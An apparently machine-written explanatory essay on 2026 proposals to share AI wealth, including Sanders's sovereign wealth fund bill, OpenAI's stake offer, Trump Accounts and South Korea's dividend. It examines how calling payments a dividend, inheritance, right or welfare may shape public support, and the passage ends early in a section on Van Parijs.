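# How the framing of payments affects public support for sharing AI-generated wealth

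## Proposals to share AI wealth and the ways of describing them

Proposals to share AI wealth would give the public part of the money that companies and their shareholders make from advanced artificial intelligence. The 2026 plans come from a socialist senator, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), members of the Trump administration and leading politicians in South Korea. Depending on the plan, the money would reach people as a yearly check, as stock in a child's investment account, or only indirectly through government spending. The plans target an *AI windfall*, meaning very large profits or gains in share value from advanced AI, beyond what was needed to bring about the investment.

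Supporters can describe the same payment from AI wealth as a dividend for part-owners, an inheritance from the generations whose knowledge went into AI systems, a right that belongs to everyone, or welfare for people in need. Researchers disagree about whether the description changes public support, and some think it matters little compared with who qualifies, who pays and which party backs the plan.

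A *frame* describes a policy in a way that emphasizes some considerations and leaves out others. A *label*, the shortest kind of frame, is the name of a payment, such as "dividend" or "welfare". Researchers measure a *framing effect* by showing different descriptions of a policy to randomly chosen groups and taking the difference between the groups' opinions.

A payment's name might affect its legitimacy as well as survey answers. *Legitimacy* here means that the public supports the payment, recipients can take it without shame, and it survives changes of government and budget. A payment could meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, it could poll well but embarrass recipients, or cause no embarrassment but lose half its value in the first bad budget year.

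Proposals to share AI profits predate ChatGPT. In 2020, researchers associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led by Cullen O'Keefe, proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would voluntarily commit in advance to donate part of any profits that became enormous relative to the world economy. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American Equity Fund that would use the tax system to make citizens shareholders. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution. Most current American plans also favor stock over cash.

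### Sanders's tax in stock

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can finance services or payments to residents. Norway and Alaska both have funds that grew out of oil revenue, and Alaska's finances the Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD), a yearly cash payment to the state's residents.

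Sanders proposes filling a federal fund with company shares. Any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would pay a tax by issuing new stock to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so its existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the business. Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but it would apply again whenever the company issued more stock, including stock for its employees, so that new issues could not dilute the public's half.

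The tax would extend beyond chatbot makers to AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics and developers of any model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. This breadth helps explain the $7 trillion estimate in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in a March funding round, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026), so half of it would supply only about $426 billion of that.

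The shares would come with votes, which a seven-member commission would cast for the public. The president would nominate the members from lists that congressional leaders drew up, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also place directors on company boards, and those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit without legal liability. Control matters to Sanders at least as much as income. His team told the Associated Press that he wanted 50% so that the public would have decision-making power (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*).

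The payments are the least settled part of the plan. The Senate text authorizes yearly appropriations equal to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, but Congress would still have to pass a law releasing it and deciding how to divide it. Sanders's office says the fund could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. That matches a $7 trillion fund, since 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,045 for each of 335 million people. Paying that amount would use up the whole year's payout and leave nothing for the other purposes.

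Calling the 5% payout a "dividend", as the press release does, raises a further difficulty. A company's dividend is cash it distributes to shareholders, and many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable when Munis (2026) raised this objection to Sanders's plan in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. Sanders answered that the American people could not lose money on stock they had not bought. That is a fair reply about the capital, but it does not explain where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell its shares, and the dividends that AI companies actually pay would probably fall far short of 5% of their value. The payout would also shrink if share prices fell, and the $7 trillion estimate dates from June, before a sell-off in AI-linked stocks that autumn.

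Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Munis judged it unlikely to become law, even though about seven in ten Americans in a June survey backed a transfer of this size. The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### OpenAI's 5%

Altman asked Sanders for a meeting in early June 2026. They talked for nearly an hour, and Altman said he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to Cappelletti and Kim. OpenAI had already published its own proposal in April, calling for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

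In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the U.S. government 5% of the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary and the goal was for other AI labs to hand over similar stakes. NBC Palm Springs valued the 5% at $42.6 billion, reported that executives had suggested Alaska's fund as a model, and noted that a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress.

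If a fund paid out 5% of that stake each year, it would distribute about $2.1 billion, or a little over $6 per resident. OpenAI's gift therefore makes sense as a source of checks only if the other labs join in and their value grows a great deal. The Decoder expects critics to see the offer as insurance, since a government that owns part of a company is more likely to rescue it. Axios points to a conflict of interest, because officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would be deciding about the government's own investment. Sanders's bill bars the use of the fund's money for bailouts. It does not remove the conflict of interest, because the government's stake would be ten times as large, although his commission would have a duty to promote public safety.

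Neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement since July.

### The Trump administration's versions

President Trump said in June that a public stake in AI "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Members of his administration have different ideas about what such a stake would involve, and the differences matter a lot to recipients.

The simplest version is for the government to own stock in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 by converting grants into shares, and that it held stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026. Trump has reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia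 too. But residents would receive no payment under this approach. Income from these holdings returns to the government with no specific use attached, as Schena (2026), an academic who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, observes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favors a sovereign wealth fund. Trump suggested one in February 2025, but Schena saw little progress on it by July 2026.

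Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly prefers to put AI equity into Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for children. This version needs the least new infrastructure because the accounts already exist. Nearly 70 million had been opened by October, more than 60 million of them through automatic enrollment (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*). Treasury rules from September 2026 let donors contribute stock. Families generally cannot sell donated shares for five years or until the account's growth period ends, whichever comes first.

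Private donors have moved faster than the government. In late November SpaceX promised one newly issued share to every active account, and Musk promised to match it from his own holdings. The two shares were worth about $255 per child, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, valued the whole pledge at more than $18 billion. SpaceX's half relies on issuing new shares, as Sanders's tax does, but its some 70 million shares would dilute existing owners by about 0.5%, compared with half under Sanders's tax.

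The accounts also combine several rules about who qualifies under one name. A *universal payment* goes to everyone in a population, whatever their income. A *means-tested payment* goes only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. Almost any child with a Social Security number can have a Trump Account, which is close to universal. The government's own $1,000 contribution goes only to citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Michael and Susan Dell's gift of $250 each to 25 million children goes to ZIP codes with median incomes below $150,000, a loose means test that depends on the neighbors' income as much as the family's.

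The White House and Musk both use the language of ownership. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) calls the accounts a "wealth-building" program, and Musk calls shares "stakes in the future economy". But Musk earlier proposed a "universal high income", paid in federal checks, as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. The findings in Sanders's bill cite that proposal.

By mid-June, the White House had not said how large an AI equity stake it wanted or what it would do with one, and it does not appear to have settled either question since.

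### South Korea's national dividend

On May 12, 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, wrote on Facebook that the country should pay citizens a dividend from the AI boom, which had enriched the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. He argued that no single company had produced the gains, according to The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). The country's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day. It recovered some of the loss after he explained that the dividend would come from "excess tax revenue" from the boom, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026).

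President Lee Jae-myung defended him on the same ground, saying the money would come from extra tax revenue and not from corporate profits, according to Bloomingbit's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reported that the presidential office, meanwhile, called the proposal the policy chief's personal view.

In August the government chose to save and invest the money instead. It announced a Future Fund of at least 100 trillion won, funded by surplus taxes from the chip boom, for young people, new industries, regional development and education. The fund would start with the 2027 budget if the National Assembly approved, according to *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026).

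In December, Kim Min-seok, who chairs the ruling Democratic Party, revived the idea of a cash payment. He proposed a "national dividend" or "K-Bonus" from the excess tax revenue while real household incomes were falling, according to the Korea Times report *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026). The party's policy chief said that a supplementary budget could pay for it. The opposition People Power Party objected, and a fiscal researcher warned that the Future Fund had too little room for flexible spending to finance a new nationwide payment. The payment was still a proposal as of December 6, 2026.

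### When new words mean a new program

Investors in Seoul seem to have read the word "dividend" in two ways. An AI dividend could mean that the state would take a new share of company profits, or that it would hand out taxes it was collecting anyway. The difference mattered to shareholders. The market's partial recovery straight after the clarification fits this reading, though one day's trading can have many causes.

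How to interpret much of the evidence on framing depends on whether new wording changes only the description of a program or also leads people to picture a different program, with other recipients, another source of money or other conditions. If support rises in the second case, people may simply be responding to what they take to be a better program, based on possibly false information they drew from its name.

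Suppose a pollster asks half a sample whether they favor an "AI dividend" and the other half whether they favor "AI welfare". People who hear "welfare" may picture payments to the poor funded by workers' taxes, while people who hear "dividend" may picture payments to everybody funded by company stock. The difference in support between the two groups would then reflect opinions about eligibility and funding as well as reactions to the word. To isolate the word's effect, the pollster would have to tell both groups the same amount, recipients, source of money and conditions, and vary only the noun. Some respondents would still skim or disbelieve the details, so it would help to ask afterward who they thought would be paid.

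Voters often hear the name of a plan and little else, so the name affects support partly through what they infer from it about the program. A campaign manager might not care whether support comes from the name or the program, but anyone who wants to know how much each contributes has to separate their effects.

Descriptions of the current proposals differ in substance as well as in style. A "dividend" is a percentage of the market value of stock in Sanders's plan and surplus tax revenue in Seoul. The recipients of the Sanders payment are "taxpayers" in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), "the American people" in the Senate text, and everyone in America in the version from Sanders's office. A retiree who owes no tax, or an immigrant without citizenship, might reasonably expect a check under one description but not another.

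### One payment of $150, described four ways

To hold the program fixed while the descriptions vary, suppose a public fund owns $1 trillion of AI stock and pays out 5% of its value, or $50 billion, each year. Divided equally among 335 million residents, that is about $150 each. Everyone gets it, including children and billionaires, and nobody has to work or prove need.

This resembles a *universal basic income* (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no test of income or work, but the amount is far too small to live on. A family of four would receive $600 a year.

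Here is the same payment under each of the four labels.

| Label | One-sentence description |
|---|---|
| Dividend | Each resident will receive $150 this year as a part-owner of the country's AI companies. |
| Inheritance | Each resident will receive $150 this year as an heir to the knowledge that earlier generations left and that AI companies now profit from. |
| Right | Each resident will receive $150 this year because everyone has a right to a share of the wealth that AI creates. |
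| Welfare | Each resident will receive $150 this year as a welfare payment from the government to help with living costs. |

The amount, the recipients and the fund are the same in every row, but the descriptions encourage different expectations. A person who has a right to $150 might expect it every year. If AI stocks lost half their value, the fund could pay only about $75. An owner would understand that the fund had a bad year, while a person who had been told the payment was a right might feel that a promise had been broken.

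The welfare row is a little odd because Americans usually use "welfare" to mean help for people with low incomes, so a reader could easily conclude that billionaires don't qualify. If the government did exclude the richer half of the population, it would be a different program, and the same $50 billion would pay about $300 to each remaining person.

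## The case that the public owns a share: dividends and inheritance

Calling a payment a "dividend" or an "inheritance" implies that the recipients already own something. Shareholders receive dividends because they own part of the company, and heirs receive an inheritance because someone left it to them. They don't have to be poor, and they aren't taking anyone else's money. People who want to share AI wealth under these names therefore have to show that the public owns some of what AI companies profit from. Writers made similar claims about land in the 1790s, and later about oil, the atmosphere and scientific knowledge.

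### Dividends from wealth that no one person created

The American entrepreneur Peter Barnes, in *With Liberty and Dividends for All* (2014), bases his case for dividends on what he calls co-owned wealth, the assets that nature or society as a whole created. These include the atmosphere, ecosystems, science, technology, and the legal and financial systems. Businesses use most of these without paying. Barnes would charge them and wire the money to every legal resident, on the principle of "one person, one share".

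The economic case depends on *rent*, the money a business receives beyond what its labor and capital would cost in a competitive market. If an oil well can produce a barrel for $20, including a normal profit, and the price is $70, the owner collects $50 of rent on every barrel without having made the oil or raised the price. A government can in theory take much of that $50 without discouraging production, because the owner still covers its costs and earns a normal profit. *Common Wealth Dividends*, a monograph, covers the history and theory of universal payments funded by fees on land, minerals and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon.

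Barnes thinks the public's share of rent is "legitimate property income" and not redistribution. In *Why you have the right to a $5K dividend from Uncle Sam*, an article for a general audience, Barnes (2014) compares paying everyone a dividend with taxing the rich and giving the money to people who pass a means test. He argues that means tests divide a country into payers who resent paying and recipients who resent being seen as welfare cases. He would send Bill Gates a dividend too, since leaving out the richest few percent would save little, and would tax everyone's dividend at their ordinary rate. He estimates that the payments could eventually reach about $5,000 per person per year, as a supplement to wages.

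Opponents can describe a carbon dividend plan as a tax. If the government charges companies for carbon permits, many of them will raise prices, so consumers will pay part of the cost of their own dividends. The same charge will look like rent to people who believe the public already owned the sky, and like an ordinary tax, with the revenue paid out as checks, to people who think nobody owned it before.

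Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, used the language of ownership but tied it much less closely to any asset. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every American adult. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he denied that this was a government program and called the recipients "the shareholders of society", but his proposal included no fund or stock. A 10% value-added tax, which taxes the value businesses add at each stage of production, would raise $700 billion to $800 billion of the roughly $2 trillion cost. Another $500 billion would come from overlap with existing income support, and Yang expected growth and lower spending on problems such as homelessness to help cover the rest.

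Yang's payment also wouldn't behave like a dividend, because it would stay at $1,000 a month however well companies did. People already on benefits would have to choose between those and the new payment, so someone receiving $700 a month would gain $300 by switching, while a millionaire would gain the full $1,000. Someone whose benefits were worth more than $1,000 would be better off keeping them, but would then pay the new tax through higher prices without getting the payment.

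*Data dividends* start from a narrower idea of ownership. Companies would share AI profits with the people whose data the systems rely on, paying them as suppliers as well as citizens. This idea doesn't imply equal payments, because some people supply far more data than others. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated several ways of dividing the money, using well-known datasets and algorithms. They found that seemingly harmless design choices could severely concentrate the payments and create gaps between demographic groups. Such a program could accurately be called a "dividend" and still pay most people almost nothing.

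### Paine's lost inheritance

The inheritance argument goes back at least to Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine held that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farming made land far more productive, but because nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, the person who improved a field ended up owning the field as well. Paine thought the owner was entitled only to the improvement and owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. He estimated that private land ownership had dispossessed more than half the inhabitants of every nation without compensating them.

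Paine's remedy was a national fund that would pay each person £15 on turning 21, "as a compensation in part" for the lost natural inheritance, and £10 a year from age 50 until death. Barnes puts these sums at roughly $17,500 and $11,667 in 2014 dollars. He gives the pension age as 55, but Paine's text has 50.

Paine calculated whether a levy on inheritances could pay for the fund in England. He took Prime Minister William Pitt's estimate that the nation's property was worth £1.3 billion and assumed that all of it was inherited about once every 30 years, or about £43.3 million a year. A levy of 10%, plus an average of another 10% on estates that went to distant relatives or strangers, would raise about £5.67 million a year. Pensions for 400,000 people would cost £4 million, and payments to 90,000 people turning 21 would cost £1.35 million. He assigned the remaining £316,666 to blind and disabled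 people under 50.

Paine proposed paying rich and poor the same amounts. He argued that equal payment would avoid "invidious distinctions" and that the natural inheritance belonged to every person in addition to whatever they had earned or their parents had left them. He expected many wealthy people not to collect the money. The payments to disabled people are the only part of the plan based on need.

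Paine also applied the levy to personal property such as money and goods, which are not gifts of nature. He argued that a person alone on an island could not become rich, and that anyone who accumulated a fortune in society owed part of it back. This argument requires only a debt to other people, not a lost inheritance. Paine wrote that he was pleading for "not charity but a right", but he also drew on ideas of inheritance, compensation and rent, so the frames that researchers would want to compare one at a time have been mixed from the beginning.

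### From land to knowledge

Two centuries after Paine, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a similar argument about knowledge in *A Basic Income for All*. He asked why people in rich countries earn so much more than people in poor ones, and dismissed laziness as a main cause. He attributed most of the difference to "social capital", chiefly stored knowledge such as technology and the skills of running organizations and governments. People get access to it largely by belonging to a particular society. Given the gap between the poorest and richest countries, he found it hard to believe that social capital produced less than about 90% of income in the United States or northwestern Europe.

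Simon suggested that half the revenue from a flat 70% income tax could pay for all existing government programs. The other half would give every inhabitant a "patrimony", or inheritance, of about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their incomes, three times the 10% he roughly guessed they had earned for themselves.

The 90% can't be taken directly as society's rightful share, though. Simon's comparison suggests how much output would disappear if workers lost the knowledge and institutions around them. But output would also fall by nearly 100% if the workers disappeared and the knowledge remained. Production needs both, so credit calculated this way adds up to almost twice the total. The comparison does support Simon's weaker claim that a person's income depends enormously on the society they happen to be born into.

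Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *Unjust Deserts*, arrived at a similar figure, attributing up to 90% of current economic output to a collective inheritance. A Dollars & Sense review, *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly*, traces their reasoning through older economists. David Ricardo showed that rent comes from outside forces, not from the efforts of the person who collects it, and John Stuart Mill and others judged that such unearned income should belong to society. Alperovitz and Daly added that people in more advanced societies depend more on knowledge left by earlier generations, so as the world gets richer, individuals can claim credit for a smaller share of what they make. They ask whether society doesn't deserve a very significant share of the fortune of Warren Buffett, then worth more than $60 billion.

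The philosopher Elaine Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, replied that their redistributive conclusion does not follow and that they misapply the concept of justice. Their argument also has a gap, because even if Buffett did not earn most of his fortune, his neighbors did not earn it either. Calling the knowledge behind it an "inheritance" fills the gap by making everyone an heir. But the inventors of calculus and the transistor left no will, and a critic can say that they left their ideas for anyone to use, profitably or not.

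The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed an actual inheritance for citizens in their book *The Stakeholder Society*. In *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?*, Ackerman describes a "citizenship inheritance" of $80,000 for each young American, arguing that generations of police officers and teachers, as well as financiers, produced the nation's wealth. About 3.5 million people a year would qualify. They could spend the money on anything once they finished high school, and the 15% or so who dropped out would receive only the interest. A yearly 2% tax on household wealth above $1.5 million would pay for it.

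*Saying No to Stakeholding*, a critical review in the Michigan Law Review, opens with the publisher's sentence about how America could make good on its promise of equal opportunity, but leaves the plan's catchphrase blank. It asks readers how they would fill the blank, given that the plan costs $255 billion a year. Many people would presumably think of schools or health care before checks for 21-year-olds. The same question applies to AI dividends, because showing that the public owns the money wouldn't show that the government should hand it out as cash.

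The two kinds of ownership claim tend to produce different payments, although the authors don't always follow the pattern.

| Plan | Who gets paid | Shares | How often | Does need matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Every legal resident, including children | Equal | Regularly | No, though the income tax would take more back from the rich |
| Yang's Freedom Dividend | Every adult | Equal, but existing benefits reduce the gain | Monthly | No |
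| Data dividends | People who supplied data | Potentially very unequal | Depends on design | No |
| Paine | Everyone at 21 and everyone from 50 | Equal within each age group | £15 once, then £10 a year | Only for disabled people under 50 |
| Simon | Every inhabitant | Equal | Yearly | No |
| Ackerman and Alstott | Young citizens | Equal for high school graduates | Once | No |

Whether people are paid yearly or once changes what they can do with the money. A $1 trillion AI fund that paid every resident $150 a year would give each of them $12,000 over an 80-year life. If it paid the same $50 billion a year as an inheritance to the 3.5 million people who would qualify each year under Ackerman's rules, each would receive a single payment of about $14,000. A yearly check might cover a utility bill, while the single payment could pay for a training course or a used car. Trump Accounts, which hold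 stock for a child for years before the family can use it, are closer to Ackerman and Alstott's stake than to a yearly dividend.

### Does the public own what AI companies build with?

Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published shortly before he introduced his bill in June 2026, applies the ownership argument to AI. He describes AI as a product of "our collective intelligence", which companies took without permission or payment, and concludes that the wealth must benefit humanity. Applied to a national payment, the argument needs five premises:

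1. Companies could not have built their AI models without humanity's shared writing and knowledge.
2. That material accounts for a large part of the models' value.
3. The material belongs to the public in common.
4. Companies that profit from common property owe its owners a share.
5. The owners are the residents of one country, in equal amounts.

Few people dispute that AI models depend on shared writing. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer Peter Williams (2026) points out that companies train the major models on nearly the entire internet. He quotes a legal filing in which OpenAI said it was impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material.

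Williams goes further and argues that the training material accounts for most of the value. He relies on a 2025 study by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who estimated what it would cost to pay people to produce the text. They found that it would exceed everything else companies spend on building a model, even under cautious assumptions that understate the cost of creating the Encyclopaedia Britannica by a factor of 400. Williams concludes that the companies' own work is incidental by comparison.

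The cost of replacing an input is a poor guide to how much of the profit it creates. Air would be extremely expensive to replace, but it isn't the source of airlines' profits. Williams also notes that competing companies start from the same public data, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages, and takes this as a sign of how much the data matters. The data does matter, but because competitors share it, it is an unlikely source of any one company's *extra* profit. If every company can use the same text for free, competition should pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices. Large profits would then come from something rivals can't easily get, such as scarce chips, private data, skilled staff or a head start. The public could still tax those profits as rent under Barnes's definition, which includes monopoly profits. But that would be a case for taxing market power, and it would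 apply even to a company that had paid for all the text it used.

Common ownership of the material is harder to establish because much of it has particular owners. Sanders says that companies have "essentially stolen" the creative work of millions of writers, artists and others, but the remedy for stealing a novelist's book is to pay the novelist, and a check to every resident would mostly go to other people. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* took that approach, compensating authors and publishers for pirated books. Williams calls such sums a pittance beside the trillions the companies hope to earn.

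Defenders of the public's claim have two reasonable answers. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right? (2025)* cites the expiry of patents and copyrights, which returns works to the public, as a sign that the law already treats knowledge as ultimately common. This supports a public claim to Shakespeare's plays better than one to last year's blog posts, which living people wrote and still own. The other answer applies Paine's logic. Buying a field didn't cancel the ground-rent, because the seller never owned the earth itself. Similarly, a license from a novelist would settle the novelist's claim, but perhaps not the public's claim to the language, genres and ideas the novelist inherited.

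It is also unclear whether profiting from a commons creates a debt. People often use shared knowledge to make money, and a plumber who learns a repair from a free online video doesn't owe the public a dividend. Paine could argue that landowners had shut other people out, but a company that trains on an encyclopedia leaves it available to everyone else. Williams accepts this difference but still compares AI to *enclosure*, in which English landowners, mostly between 1600 and 1800, turned common fields into private property. He argues that AI companies convert shared work into private wealth on an industrial scale and without meaningful consent. He also argues that they damage the communities that maintain the commons, which have to deal with floods of worthless AI-made material that he calls "slop spam".

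Paine's argument requires that the public has lost something, and the damage from AI slop is such a loss. The volunteers and scholars who sort through the slop bear more of that damage than the average resident, but equal checks would compensate them no more than anyone else and would not repair the communities.

The argument is least secure where it moves from humanity to one country. People all over the world wrote what is on the internet. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world, so everyone has a claim to gain materially from it, including people who contributed nothing directly. One of their five arguments concerns the "global tree of knowledge", the collective practice by which people create knowledge. If they are right, a Kenyan or Indian has as good a claim as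 an American, and a fund that pays only Americans keeps other people's shares. The practical defense is that the United States can tax American companies and can't easily run a payment system for eight billion people, but that is an argument about what governments can do, not about who owns a share. Simon explicitly set aside the question of justice between nations.

### AI and oil

Sanders calls humanity's accumulated knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil" and cites the oil-funded wealth funds of Norway and Alaska. Yang made a similar comparison during his presidential campaign. In GZERO World's interview *Andrew Yang Shows His Work*, he said that technology was the oil of the 21st century and that Americans saw none of the value of their data.

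AI companies didn't write the internet, just as oil companies didn't make Alaska's oil. In other respects, the comparison makes the public's legal position look stronger than it is. Alaska's citizens own the state's minerals, and the state held that title before companies pumped any oil from its land, so companies knew when they invested that they would have to pay. With AI, the public would be claiming ownership after companies had trained the models and investors had bought the stock. The timing doesn't make the claim wrong, but it makes the claim look like confiscation to investors, unlike a royalty agreed in advance.

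Oil is also finite. When a company sells a barrel of Alaska's oil, Alaskans have one barrel fewer, and a dividend compensates them for the loss, but training on a text doesn't use it up. And oil lies in a particular place with a particular government, while knowledge doesn't.

Land may be a better comparison, because Paine distinguished its natural value from the much greater value that farming adds. A web archive likewise has some value in raw form and much more once someone has turned it into a working model. Paine defended the farmer's right to the added value as firmly as he attacked the monopoly on the natural value.

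### What the companies paid for and risked

AI companies pay for much of what goes into their models, including chips, electricity, engineers and increasingly their own private data. Investors also risked their money, and the public would not have reimbursed them if the technology had failed. Sanders's point that Americans could not lose money on stock they hadn't bought also implies that the public would be an unusual owner, sharing the gains but none of the investment losses.

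These facts weaken the public's claim to the whole value of a company more than its claim to a windfall. Because a windfall excludes the return that made the investment worthwhile, a tax on the windfall alone would leave the reward for risk intact. Sanders's tax would take half the stock whether or not the company had earned a windfall, and would therefore take part of the ordinary return as well. (Investors might also expect a second "one-time" tax on whatever they build next.)

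Paine proposed taking a tenth of the property that passed at death. He also wrote that farming had multiplied the value of land by ten. He doesn't explicitly connect the two figures, but they fit, since land that has grown tenfold in value owes a tenth of its value to nature. Nobody has a comparable multiple for AI. Someone who accepts Williams's account might put the public's share near Simon's 90%, while an AI executive might think OpenAI's 5% generous. Sanders's 50% lies between them, with no calculation to support it. The ownership argument can establish that the public is owed something, but political bargaining will set the percentage.

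Simon's argument also applies far beyond AI. If inherited knowledge produces most income, then drug companies, banks and law firms owe the public as much as OpenAI does, and Paine's levy covered nearly every kind of property. A supporter who wants to single out AI companies needs a further reason, such as the size of the expected windfall or the companies' direct copying of the shared material.

### When the government becomes a shareholder

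The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but think that public stock ownership would work against them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they warn that a government that owned AI stock would gain whenever AI companies did, which would give it reasons to loosen regulation, suppress competition and push people to adopt AI that wasn't ready. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, for example, the public's holding would double in value, and fund managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to get more back in favorable policy than they give up in stock.

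Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier cite two precedents to question whether owning shares lets the public steer companies. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener, and they say that dependence on those companies has held back the country's climate policy. American public pension funds, which must earn money for retirees, rarely use their shares to serve the wider public. Sanders and Schneier would instead share the wealth through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on data centers' energy use, and influence private companies by having them compete with publicly run AI models, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

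Senator Sanders answers in his op-ed that voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens, which a passive investor couldn't do. This answer is much stronger for his 50% stake than for OpenAI's 5%, which would give the government an interest in profits but little power over how the company earns them.

A supporter of the fund could add that taxes create the same temptation. A government that taxes data centers' energy use collects more when they use more energy. South Korea's planned Future Fund depends on tax revenue from chipmakers, which gives the government another reason to protect their profits. The Norwegian example is ambiguous because Norway's wealth fund invests abroad, and the state depends on oil largely through taxes and its direct ownership of domestic production.

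Still, a dividend linked to share prices would extend the conflict to every household. If payments were as large as Sanders's office expects, a new safety rule that cut the value of AI stocks by 10% would eventually cost a family of four more than $400 a year. People who regard themselves as part-owners would have a shareholder's reason to oppose the rule, and they would tell politicians so. A one-time inheritance would weaken this link because most voters would already have received their money.

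### Evidence about the words themselves

In *How to Save the Middle Class When Jobs Dont Pay*, Barnes says that Americans have failed to agree on a guaranteed income mostly because of the stories around it: whether it is welfare or redistribution, and whether it means higher taxes. This claim is testable, but he supports it mainly with the example of Alaska, where the source of the money and the eligibility rules, as well as the story, differ from those of ordinary welfare.

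In a GZERO World interview, Yang said he called his plan a freedom dividend because "it tests better". He said his team had tried several names for universal basic income and this one was the most popular. He gave no percentages, sample size or question wording, so we can't tell from the interview how large its lead was. Even if the lead was large, we couldn't tell how much of it came from "dividend", because the name also contains the word "freedom".

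There is less evidence on "inheritance". Paine, Simon and Ackerman argue that people should think of a payment as an inheritance, but their writings contain no data on how the public responds to the word. It could help, since few people think an heir lazy for accepting a bequest. It could also remind people of rich families and unearned money, or of the estate taxes that Ackerman's opponents call the "death tax". A voter who believes that parents should be able to leave everything to their children might like receiving a citizen's inheritance but object to funding it with a tax on estates, as Paine proposed.

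Attitudes to private inheritance can't replace a test of public support for the AI proposals, because those would mostly be funded by company stock or tax revenue and would leave family estates alone. A direct test would compare support for the same AI payment when it is called an "inheritance" and when it is called a "dividend."

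## The case for a universal right and the case for help according to need

Supporters of a dividend or an inheritance have to show that the public owns something AI companies use. Two older arguments for public payments don't depend on this. One is that society owes every person a secure income, so officials should not ask for proof of need or good behavior. The other is that public money should go to people who need it through no fault of their own, or who contribute something in return. The $150 payment in the example is much too small under the first view and goes to far too many people under the second.

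### Income as a right

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs based his case for an unconditional income on freedom. A person is formally free to do something if nobody stops her, but she has *real freedom* to do it only if she also has the means. A cashier with no savings is formally free to quit an abusive job, but she lacks the real freedom to quit if she would miss next month's rent. Van Parijs concludes that a just society would pay everyone the highest unconditional income it could sustain, after protecting basic liberties and giving extra help to people with serious disabilities.

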